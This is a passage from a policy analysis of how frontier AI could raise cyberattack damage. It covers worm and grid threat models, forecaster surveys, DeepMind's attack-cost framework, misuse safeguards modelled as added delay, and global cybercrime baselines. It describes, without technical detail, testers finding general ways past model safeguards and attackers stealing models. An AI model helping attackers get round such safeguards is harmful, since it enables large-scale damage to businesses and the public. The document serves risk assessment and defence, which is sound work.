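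Prices also suggest that few lone professionals can make elite exploits. Brokers who buy exploits for governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite one, and that price would collapse if tens of thousands of lone professionals could supply them. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort through 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. About four met their definition between 2020 and 2024, and five in 2025 alone. None came from an amateur or a lone criminal. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

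But the same episode also counts against the idea that the exploit is the bottleneck. If the exploit had been the only obstacle, some of the million or so hobbyists and lone professionals should have produced a damaging worm once it was freely available, but none did. An unidentified developer released a third worm a month after the leak, but it had no destructive function and the developer soon withdrew it. WannaCry was full of errors, although state hackers wrote it. The other tasks were evidently hard too, at least in the few months before most users had updated their software.

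The effect of an AI-written exploit depends on whether AI also helps with the other tasks needed to produce a worm. Halstead and Righetti give an OC2 hacker an 8 percent chance of completing those tasks within a year. If AI gave a quarter of these hackers an elite exploit and no other help, only about 2 percent of all OC2 hackers could produce a worm. If it also made the other tasks easy, the share would approach 25 percent. Halstead and Righetti think a model that can write elite exploits would probably help with the other tasks, because both depend on general coding ability. That is plausible, but the events of 2017 can't confirm it, because the leak provided exploits without coding help.

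Expert reviewers also suggested other kinds of worm that might do similar damage without an elite exploit. The report leaves these for later work but says they could require different capability thresholds, which a model might reach earlier. A company that watched only for elite exploits could then react too late.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. These figures are rough but better than those for earlier worms. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for one worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

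Halstead and Righetti found one academic study of NotPetya's damage that explained its method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up the losses that eight large companies outside Ukraine had reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared 233 customers of those companies with similar businesses that had no such link, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profit. The total of $9.1 billion may be too high, because some lost sales went to competitors or happened later. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all of Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred.

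A second method gives a much smaller worldwide total of about $2.6 billion. It starts with the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, then extrapolates from the loss per infection there, adjusting for how much richer other affected countries were. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. GovAI gives more weight to the academic study and treats $3 billion to $10 billion as the plausible range.

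The WannaCry figure is less well supported. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would have been about $4 billion. That is probably an upper limit, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. Scaling up from losses of about £6 million at English hospitals and clinics gives around $1 billion, but Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in the assumptions this requires.

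A future worm could be much worse than either. The upper end of their damage range is about $150 billion, taken from scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. The lower end is $10 billion in their chapter on damage, but $1 billion in the simulation that produces their main results. This inconsistency affects the totals because damage multiplies everything else in the formula.

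### What the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part, though two experts answered only a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. Participants received about $700 each on average and a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates. Unlike SaferAI's panel, they had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report.

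Respondents gave one set of answers for a world without further progress in AI and another for a world with "Elite Exploit Uplift". In the second world, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI enables 25 percent of OC2 hackers to find the necessary flaws and write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that the AI was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and modify it, and had no safeguards. Most did not expect AI to reach this level until around 2030, a forecast the authors already consider conservative.

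Halstead and Righetti then estimated the effect of the advance in three ways:

- **From the formula.** Expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For each group, the 90 percent confidence interval for expected damage covers a factor of between ten and a hundred.
- **From a direct question about one large attack.** The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41 percent, three and a half times the figure without the advance. The median superforecaster's answer tripled, to 15 percent.
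- **From a direct question about all worms together.** Expected damage in 2026 rises from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

The baselines in the last set look far too high. Destructive worms have cost on the order of $1 billion a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' figures implausible. The way they asked the question may partly explain the high figures. Respondents assigned a probability to each range of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in its range and added the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected total. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand by intuition,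 but the lower probability would add only $100 million to $1 billion.

The relative increase is roughly three to five times on both direct questions. It is steadier than the dollar increase because much of a respondent's error about the baseline cancels in a ratio but not in a difference.

Halstead and Righetti note that the three groups agree on the order of magnitude even though they disagree about the inputs. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because some of it comes from the method. The survey didn't ask about the damage from a worm, so Halstead and Righetti applied their own damage range to everyone's probabilities. They also moved their estimates of OC3 and OC4 capability towards the survey results because their own evidence was ambiguous. The groups still disagree about which attackers would cause the damage, which affects what a company should do about it.

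### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The survey also asked how two policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, relative to open-weight release with no safeguards, if AI had reached the uplift condition.

Under the first policy, companies keep their models on their own servers, train them to refuse requests for exploits, and protect them against theft by most individual hackers. Five testers can't find a general way past the safeguards in a week, but ten can within two months. Under the second policy, the public gets the same protected version, while selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers) get an unrestricted one. After four months, the company releases the model's weights to everyone without safeguards.

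The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many thought safeguards would mainly stop OC1 and OC2 actors, because more capable attackers could get around them or steal the model and sell its services to others. These safeguards can remove less of the risk if more of it comes from states.

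Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. One reason it might not be is that users take time to install updates. Halstead and Righetti, writing for GovAI, think it plausible that 90 percent of users of common software install an update within two weeks to three months. If that takes three months, defenders would have one month to find the flaws and write the fixes. Some respondents also argued that the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

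A harder question is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Both can use it to find flaws. Attackers can then write exploits faster and defenders can write fixes faster, but AI does less to get millions of users to install the fixes. The researchers therefore expect a new model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months. After perhaps six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit as new software that its makers have checked with AI replaces the old. The effect beyond that is unclear. The risk formula includes no benefit to defenders, so the increase of $1 billion to $10 billion is a better estimate for the dangerous early period than for the long term.

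### The power grid, where no bottleneck appears

Van der Merwe applied similar reasoning to an attack that many officials fear and found much less to measure. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from $100 billion in damage and works backwards to what attackers would need. They would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

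Real incidents are small by comparison. *UK Power Plant Outage Puts Cyber Governance in Focus* (Millares, 2026) describes a reported attack in July that took one small British generator offline for four days. Insurers have imagined attacks on the larger scale for years. In 2015, Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack cut off power to 93 million Americans in 15 states, with a benchmark likelihood of one in 200 (Fortune, 2015). Lloyd's wanted to estimate the cost of such a blackout, and found that insurers could lose $71 billion or more. Van der Merwe asks what attackers would have to be able to do, which is more useful to an AI company because the company can compare the answer with its tests.

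Van der Merwe examined two broad ways of causing such a blackout and found no narrow technical bottleneck in either. Attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. The main constraint is the size and organisation of the operation. This resembles the five-step attack with a 30 percent chance at each step, where an AI model that mastered one task would change little.

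Van der Merwe concludes that companies shouldn't use the $100 billion scenario to trigger expensive safeguards designed for it. An AI system that could enable less skilled groups to carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but outside a war, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them. It is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

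A grid attack causing $10 billion in damage looks like a different kind of problem from one causing $100 billion, as well as an easier one, and van der Merwe suggests it as a better basis for capability thresholds. This matters for high damage thresholds such as OpenAI's. If the grid analysis is right, a company that waited for evidence that a model could cause a $100 billion blackout might get it only after the same model had become dangerous in other ways.

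### What a single scenario leaves out

The worm study is useful mainly because it gives a condition that someone could test. A company could recruit OC2 hackers, give them a model for three months, and count how many develop an elite exploit. If a quarter succeed, the company can start from the study's published estimate of the harm, which states its assumptions so that others can dispute them. Halstead and Righetti could also compare their results with real worms and real losses. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover far more kinds of crime, but rely mostly on simulated experts.

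Studying one scenario in depth works best when the attack has a single narrow bottleneck, so researchers who use this method will tend to study such attacks. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because a narrow bottleneck seemed likely there, and wrote that espionage and attacks on infrastructure depend on a broader set of skills. That is a sensible way to choose a first project, but it is not evidence that worms account for most of the risk.

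Security specialists don't agree on what to fear most either. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defence official, was most worried about health care. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he expects the worst attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use the best tools on everything at once. Such an attack would be nearly the opposite of a worm, which spreads to any vulnerable machine it can reach.

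Studying many scenarios in this depth is slow. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists four reports between December 2025 and July 2026, on bioterrorism, the cost of cybercrime, worms and the grid. The survey for the worm report ended in January, and by the time the report appeared in July, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than those the respondents knew.

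The worm estimate doesn't cover all the harm from the one ability it is based on. Spies could use elite exploits too, and GovAI leaves out both those costs and the benefits to defenders. The total effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the worm estimate.

Studying a single scenario is therefore better for showing that a model needs safeguards than for showing that it doesn't. An expected increase in damage of billions of dollars a year from worms alone is a good reason to test for elite exploits and prepare a response, even if no other scenario has been studied. But a model that produced none in testing could still help criminals defraud small businesses, because such fraud doesn't require elite exploits.

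## The view that attackers' savings should be measured

Criminals who defraud small businesses already know how to do it. AI may help them mainly by letting them carry out each attack with fewer resources, so that the same group can attack more victims, including ones that used to be too much trouble. Some researchers therefore treat uplift as the money, working time and scarce expertise that AI saves attackers on each attack.

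For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth attempting when

probability of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 on each attempted attack and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $50,000 on average, and the criminal will ignore any victim likely to pay less. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50 but the success rate drops to one in a hundred, each success costs $5,000, and a victim who would pay $10,000 becomes worth attacking. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would think that AI had made the criminal less dangerous. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents' attacks can be profitable even if they rarely succeed, as long as attackers can make enough of them.

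*Offense at Scale* (2026), by the security company Irregular, describes a software company with 50 employees that expert hackers mostly leave alone. Its defences may be poor, but the hackers have more valuable targets. Irregular calls this situation "attacker scarcity", and the protection it gives disappears if AI makes expert work cheap. This happens even if AI only speeds up the steps that used to need a specialist and doesn't carry out the whole attack.

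### DeepMind's basket of attacks

The most developed version of this approach comes from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a collapse in the time, money or rare skill that some stages of an attack have required. Borrowing a method from inflation statistics, they would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods, and update the basket as attackers change their habits.

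To fill the basket, the researchers used more than 12,000 records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with databases of past attacks. The 12,000 records are instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, though they are sometimes described as AI-powered attacks. Many are mundane, such as looking up a published software flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The records don't show that the help was useful or that an attack followed. They draw on how hacking groups identified by Google used its own Gemini models, so they reveal less about everyone else.

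The researchers chose seven kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website or network with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two common attacks on websites. They favoured attacks that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion is sensible for finding dangers, but it would bias a cost index, just as a price index would exaggerate the general fall in prices if statisticians filled its basket with goods they expected to get cheaper.

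Next, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10 percent of an attack's resources. They recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts and gave them 13 famous attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and NotPetya. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI, and what else it would cost. Each attack got a second opinion, and the researchers converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

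| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
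| Actions on objectives | Steals, disrupts or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

The shares add up to about 100 percent, so they seem to be averages over all 13 attacks. One attack can change them a lot. Without SolarWinds, a large espionage operation discovered in 2020, the average cost of the last stage drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

The 10 percent rule is also rather loose. If an attack's costs were spread equally over seven stages, each would account for about 14 percent and all seven would count as bottlenecks. GovAI's idea of a bottleneck is much narrower, a single rare ability that holds attackers back.

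An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its stages, so savings at one stage can reduce the total only by that stage's share. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack on this list would cost about 36 percent less. If reconnaissance were free as well, it would cost about 55 percent less. That is a large saving, but AI would need to help at most of the stages for the cost to collapse. Probabilities of success multiply across stages, so fixing a single weak step can have a much larger effect.

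### What the tests measured

The third stage of DeepMind's framework is to test how much AI reduces an attacker's cost of getting past each bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The fourth stage combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

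They tried this on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The model solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40 percent of tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only about 6 percent of those that involved exploiting software flaws. It often got commands slightly wrong or kept trying small variations of a plan that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that AI could make attackers faster but couldn't yet give them breakthrough abilities.

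Those results, from March 2025, are out of date. OpenAI has since treated GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, as its first model with "High" cyber capability, and Irregular reports that models are starting to solve problems that used to require an expert. Google explained in February 2025 that its safety framework sets an "alert threshold" for tests that give early warning of a dangerous capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, which tracks company documents.

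The method has held up better than the results, but the 2025 paper does not measure how much attackers' costs fall. It reports the percentage of challenges the model solved and a heatmap of *potential* savings at each stage, without dollar figures. A success rate is hard to convert into a saving because, if an AI model solves half of a set of tasks, a person still has to do the other half and may have to check which tasks the model solved.

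Some later work does measure costs, though for much smaller jobs. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) used language models to draw "attack graphs", which are maps of the possible routes through a computer system. Each exercise cost between 5 and 64 cents with a model, and would have cost $22.50 to $67.50 with a human expert. That made AI 62 to 450 times cheaper for this task, which is analysis rather than an attack. The ratio also depends on what the human earns. The study assumed $45 an hour, whereas DeepMind's salary figure works out at about $250 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, which would make the ratio more than five times as large.

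The price of running a model can mislead in another way. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) repeats an early finding that GPT-4 could exploit some known flaws for a few dollars each. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that the economics of software flaws involve much more than the cost of a model call. A possible flaw, a confirmed flaw and a reliable exploit have different buyers and prices. AI could make possible flaws almost free to find while reliable exploits stay expensive. The number of possible flaws found would then be a poor measure of what attackers had saved.

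### Safeguards as extra time

Measuring attackers' time and money is also a convenient way to model a company's safeguards. A filter that blocks harmful requests or a rule that bans suspicious accounts slows misuse without changing what the AI model can do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses this delay to estimate annual harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, an imaginary developer wants to show that expected harm stays below a set limit.

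The attackers in this model are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists estimate how many attempts people make in a year, how much damage a success would do, and how long novices persist before they give up. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time. There are three such curves, one for a world without the AI assistant, one for the assistant without safeguards, and one for the assistant with them. For each curve,

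annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Uplift is the annual harm with the protected assistant minus the annual harm with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip, because the text defines a separate curve for it.)

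Paid testers supply the remaining input, which is how much time the safeguards would cost a novice. If someone could do a certain amount of work in *w* days with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add *e* days, then

p with safeguards (w + e) = p without safeguards (w)

The user gets to the same place later, and by then many people will have given up.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten people attempt an attack each year, and each success would cause $100 million in damage. Six of them quit after one month and four quit after four months.

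| | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after four months | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | $4 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 10% | $46 million |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 3% | $12 million |

The unprotected assistant adds $42 million a year and the protected one adds $8 million, so the safeguards remove about four fifths of the uplift, even though they never stop anyone outright. Company policies call safeguards "sufficient" without giving this estimate.

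Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. This is odd for a model about cost, since cheaper attacks should attract more attackers, a concern DeepMind's researchers share. The model also assumes that novices keep asking the assistant for the same help however long it takes. Under this assumption, very strong safeguards would leave users worse off than if the assistant didn't exist, making the uplift negative. A real attacker would stop using the assistant and carry on without it. An analyst could correct this by never letting the curve for the safeguarded assistant fall below the curve for no assistant.

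The approach can also be used to estimate how quickly a company must react when a safeguard fails. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to make progress. A developer who promised to fix such problems within a month would therefore be in time. But a month is short enough only for slow kinds of harm. If an attacker needs only a few answers and a few days, as could be true of many cyberattacks, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

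### Cost compared with probability

SaferAI estimates a probability for each step of an attack and puts much less weight on the resources an attacker spends. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that probability works for a wider range of dangers, and that it is easier to combine across steps because it always has a clear definition. Resources include time, money and knowledge, and somebody has to decide how to convert one into another.

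This is a serious objection to DeepMind's survey. Multiplying days of work by a Google salary gives a single figure, but a criminal gang pays different wages, and a government agency may care more about secrecy than salaries. Knowledge is even harder to price. A typical Google expert might need 40 days for a step that a teenager could not complete in ten years, so for the teenager the step has no meaningful cost, only a near-zero chance of completing it. DeepMind's own work on other dangers doesn't rely on cost alone. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (2025) frames chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios in terms of additional expected harm, and describes the estimates as highly uncertain.

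On the other hand, cost helps explain why someone decides to attack, whereas the probability of success describes an attack already decided on. SaferAI considers economics when it estimates the number of attempts, but it doesn't properly connect the factors in its model. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate might attract more attackers by reducing wasted effort and raising profit. They acknowledge in their methodology paper that the model doesn't measure this link. If AI doubled the success rate and the extra profit then doubled the number of attackers, the risk would quadruple, but an expert who estimated the two factors separately might miss the second doubling.

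The two measures can also identify different bottlenecks. An expensive step may be quite reliable for a patient team with enough money, while a cheap one, such as sending a fraudulent message, fails nearly every time. Making the first step cheaper with AI mostly leads to more attempts, whereas improving the second mostly leads to more successes per attempt. A company that measured only one could put its safeguards on the wrong step.

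Murray and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and admit that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift. That seems right for crimes that people commit for profit. It is less convincing for governments, which can often afford an attack already and hold back for fear of retaliation. Even for profitable crime, getting from DeepMind's cost score to damage would still require estimates of the factors in SaferAI's equation: how many more attacks a given saving would cause, how many would succeed and what each would cost its victim.

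### What happens when safeguards and defenders are left out

In its nine cyber models, SaferAI assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. The cyber report explains that even the leading models' safeguards have remained unreliable, so determined attackers can obtain most of what they want. As safeguards improve, Murray and colleagues would add a factor for the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted use of the relevant abilities.

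That factor should apply only to the marginal risk, because criminals without the AI can go on attacking as before:

expected harm = baseline risk + probability of access × marginal risk with full access

If full access would add $100 million a year and 40 percent of attackers could get it, the AI would add $40 million. Leaving out the access factor is the same as setting it to 100 percent. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model would be without protection, but it can't show whether a safeguard is worth having. The attackers most likely to get access may also be the ones who would do the most damage with it, in which case a single average would make the safeguards look better than they are. The factor also treats access as all or nothing, whereas the time-based model can represent an attacker who gets some help, slowly.

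Leaving out defenders could matter more. SaferAI doesn't model how companies would respond to AI-assisted attacks, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner. That argument is good for the first months after a new ability appears, but weaker for a whole year, which is the period the models cover. Suppose AI raises an attack's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, but defenders' own use of AI then stops 40 percent of the attacks that would have worked. The chance falls to 9 percent, lower than before anyone had AI. A model without defenders would show a 50 percent increase. Murray and colleagues do say that their results assume no improvement in defences and are not forecasts.

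Sources disagree about how much defenders will gain. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* is fairly hopeful, because AI also makes it cheaper to understand unfamiliar code, confirm that a flaw is real and draft a fix. Irregular expects attackers to benefit more, because they can choose the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything and pay to investigate every alert, including false ones. Neither reports measured costs for both sides. Defenders' practices also affect which capabilities count as dangerous, since the Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability that is advanced today may become a routine part of defence.

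Cost would at least let analysts compare different protections. Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an AI-assisted attack, which could apply to both a filter on the AI model and better monitoring of a company's network. This measure suits some other defences less well. Good backups, for example, may do little to slow an attacker, but they make a successful attack less harmful. Clymer and colleagues would count such defences as lowering the damage per successful attack, and defences such as repairing software flaws as lowering the chance of success, including for attackers who don't use AI.

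## How much damage attackers cause without AI

If AI makes cybercrime 20 percent more damaging, the added damage in dollars depends on how much criminals would have caused without AI. AI would add $10 billion a year if that baseline were $50 billion, and $1 trillion if it were $5 trillion. Published estimates of the world's cybercrime losses differ by even more, from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. A company with a damage threshold in dollars therefore has to choose a baseline before it can work out how much uplift would cross the threshold.

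The most thorough attempt to settle on a figure for global cybercrime damage is GovAI's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 estimates. It takes seven directly from published sources and derives the other 20, mostly by extrapolating surveys, complaint records and similar data to the whole world.

### What counts as damage

A company that suffers a ransomware attack may pay the criminals, hire investigators, buy better security and lose customers. Lukosiute and colleagues put these costs in four categories and leave the cost of lost customers out of their total.

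| Type of cost | Examples | In the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Money that criminals steal, extort or obtain by fraud | Yes |
| Response | Outside investigators, replacement equipment, legal fees, fines | Yes |
| Defence | Staff and products that prevent attacks | Yes |
| Indirect | Lost business, stolen designs, damaged reputation, harm to hospital patients | No |

These figures exclude indirect costs because estimating them takes too much guesswork. A company that discovers spies in its network may not know for years what they took or what a rival did with it. The exclusion isn't complete, since the business figure includes some working time that staff lost during attacks.

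The total covers attacks on computers and data, as well as fraud committed using technology. It includes fraud partly because police already report AI-enabled cases, and partly because criminals often steal personal data to use in fraud later. State espionage counts in principle, but most of its cost is the value of the stolen information, which is an indirect cost.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

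In principle the calculation is simple. For each type of crime,

yearly damage = potential victims × share who become victims × average loss

and the total is the sum over all types. Official statistics give the number of potential victims fairly well, but the other two factors are much harder to measure.

The FBI's complaint centre received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Most victims never complain. In 2016 the head of the centre put the share who do at 10 to 12 percent, though the basis for this is unclear. If the share is 10 percent, and each country's losses are proportional to the size of its economy, the global figure is

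$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = about $630 billion

If 90 percent of victims complained, the same method would give about $70 billion. The calculation also assumes that victims who don't complain lose as much as those who do, although victims of large thefts have more reason to complain. Anterola and colleagues use the $16.6 billion only as a lower bound.

The largest figures come from a 2018 RAND report, whose three economic models give totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The two smaller totals are what businesses could lose if attacks on everything exposed succeeded, regardless of how likely that is. The $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. For the $22.5 trillion model, RAND started with about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, and assumed that every business in an industry loses the same share of its revenue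 as the recorded victim. Lukosiute and colleagues note that this total would be about 22 percent of the world's economic output. RAND was not trying to measure actual yearly losses, so it is a mistake to quote its figures as if they were measurements of them.

Estimates for a single type of crime can differ just as much. In South-East Asia, gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of workers worldwide by the earnings quotas that escaped workers have described, and got $111 billion to $300 billion a year. For a second estimate, they assumed that the price gangs charge to release or sell a worker reflects what that worker earns them, and got $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

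### How GovAI reaches $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of random samples, because these also reach victims who never complain to the police. They add up three parts.

**Businesses, about $200 billion.** In a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43 percent had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. About 16 percent of those had suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, including those that lost nothing, this comes to about $726 each. The global figure is then

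$726 × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 = roughly $180 billion

which the researchers round up. The 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales the British economy up to the world's. The 3 is a guess at the cost of a whole year's incidents, because the survey covered only the cost of the worst one. Businesses that noticed attacks had about 20 a year on average, so the multiplier could in theory lie anywhere from 1 to 20, and the result anywhere from about $60 billion to $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the truth is nearer the low end, since a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage. The British government itself warns against extrapolating from these costs. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost data, so one very large employer could change the average considerably.

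**Individuals (about $200 billion).** A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults covered six types of crime and implies an average loss of $49 per adult. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this, although only about 1 percent of respondents, or roughly a hundred people, had lost money to it. The researchers adjust the average for inflation, divide it by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six types represent, and scale the result up to the world. Their report lists that share as 14 percent in a table but uses 30 percent in the formula beside it. The calculation gives a little over $200 billion with 30 percent and would give about $440 billion with 14 percent.

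The researchers estimate that **defence cost about $100 billion** in 2024. Three market research firms put global cybersecurity spending that year at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The researchers take $200 billion as a midpoint and subtract half, which they assume pays for responding to incidents and is already counted in the business figure.

Without AI, attackers cause about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The report's outline also gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion without explaining the difference. The wider interval is better because changing the disputed share from 30 to 14 percent would alone raise the total to about $740 billion, which is above the narrower range.

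Scaling by GDP adds an error that is hard to judge. For example, ransomware seems to be less common in and around Russia, probably because many of the gangs operate from there. Even so, the study gives good reason to reject $10 trillion as a baseline and the FBI's $16.6 billion as a measure of the whole problem.

### How little uplift it takes

To find the uplift that would produce a given amount of extra damage, divide that amount by the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues give the results for a baseline of $500 billion. The other two columns below use the ends of their interval as baselines.

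| Added damage per year | If the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Criminals could cause a 20 percent increase in damage just by using AI to carry out familiar frauds more efficiently. Almost any popular model might cause a 0.2 percent increase if criminals found it at all useful, so a limit of $1 billion on total yearly harm would do little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

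These percentages don't show that a company is about to cross its own threshold. Company policies and California's law mostly concern single disasters, whereas the $500 billion is the sum of a year's incidents, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues therefore use it only as a guide to the order of magnitude. A fifth of the baseline is defence spending, which may not rise in proportion to crime. If AI increased only the other $400 billion, adding $100 billion would take a 25 percent rise. The uplift in the table also comes from all AI systems together, so a single company's model would account for only part of it.

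### Why aggregate data would not show it

Even a repeat of NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would add only 2 percent to GovAI's baseline and disappear in the yearly total.

Changes in cybercrime losses are hard to detect because the error in the data varies from year to year. If the error were constant, the estimates would still show whether losses had risen, even with a wide interval. But if the share of victims who complain to the FBI rose from 10 to 12 percent, reported losses would rise by 20 percent without any additional crime. The mix of crimes also changes quickly. By one measure in the GovAI report, the six crimes in the American survey fell from 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 to 14 percent in 2024, as cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew. Even if losses did rise by 20 percent, AI might not be the cause.

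Totals can also hide an effect that is limited to one crime. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the overall frequency of claims at the cyber insurer Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but claims for business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a company's email, rose by 30 percent in late 2025. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed. If business email compromise made up a quarter of all claims, this rise would increase the total by only 7.5 percent, which a small decline in other claims could cancel.

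A large and sudden change is easier to see. *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Marsh counted 105 incidents among its clients in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May, and attributed a significant number to AI. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications in October. But damage need not rise in proportion to the number of incidents, and neither Tokio Marine nor its rival Sompo has yet seen a significant effect on earnings.

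### Counting criminals and their failures

A global damage total is too coarse for SaferAI's nine scenarios, because each needs its own baseline value for each of the four factors in the risk equation. In Murray and colleagues' published example, skilled criminal groups use ransomware to extort small companies.

Murray and colleagues found no count of such groups, so they estimated it. They started with an estimate of 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They narrowed this to the share that were probably ten-person groups, then to the share of those that attack companies of the right size, and after two more steps had about ten groups. For one step, the published figures they consulted ranged from 30 to 96 percent, partly because the sources measured different things. Their final range is 1 to 40 groups.

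The number of attempts was harder still, because there is very little data on attacks that fail. One published figure, 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, would mean that each criminal made about 160,000 attempts a year. It probably counts every fraudulent email or automated scan. The team made three calculations of its own instead:

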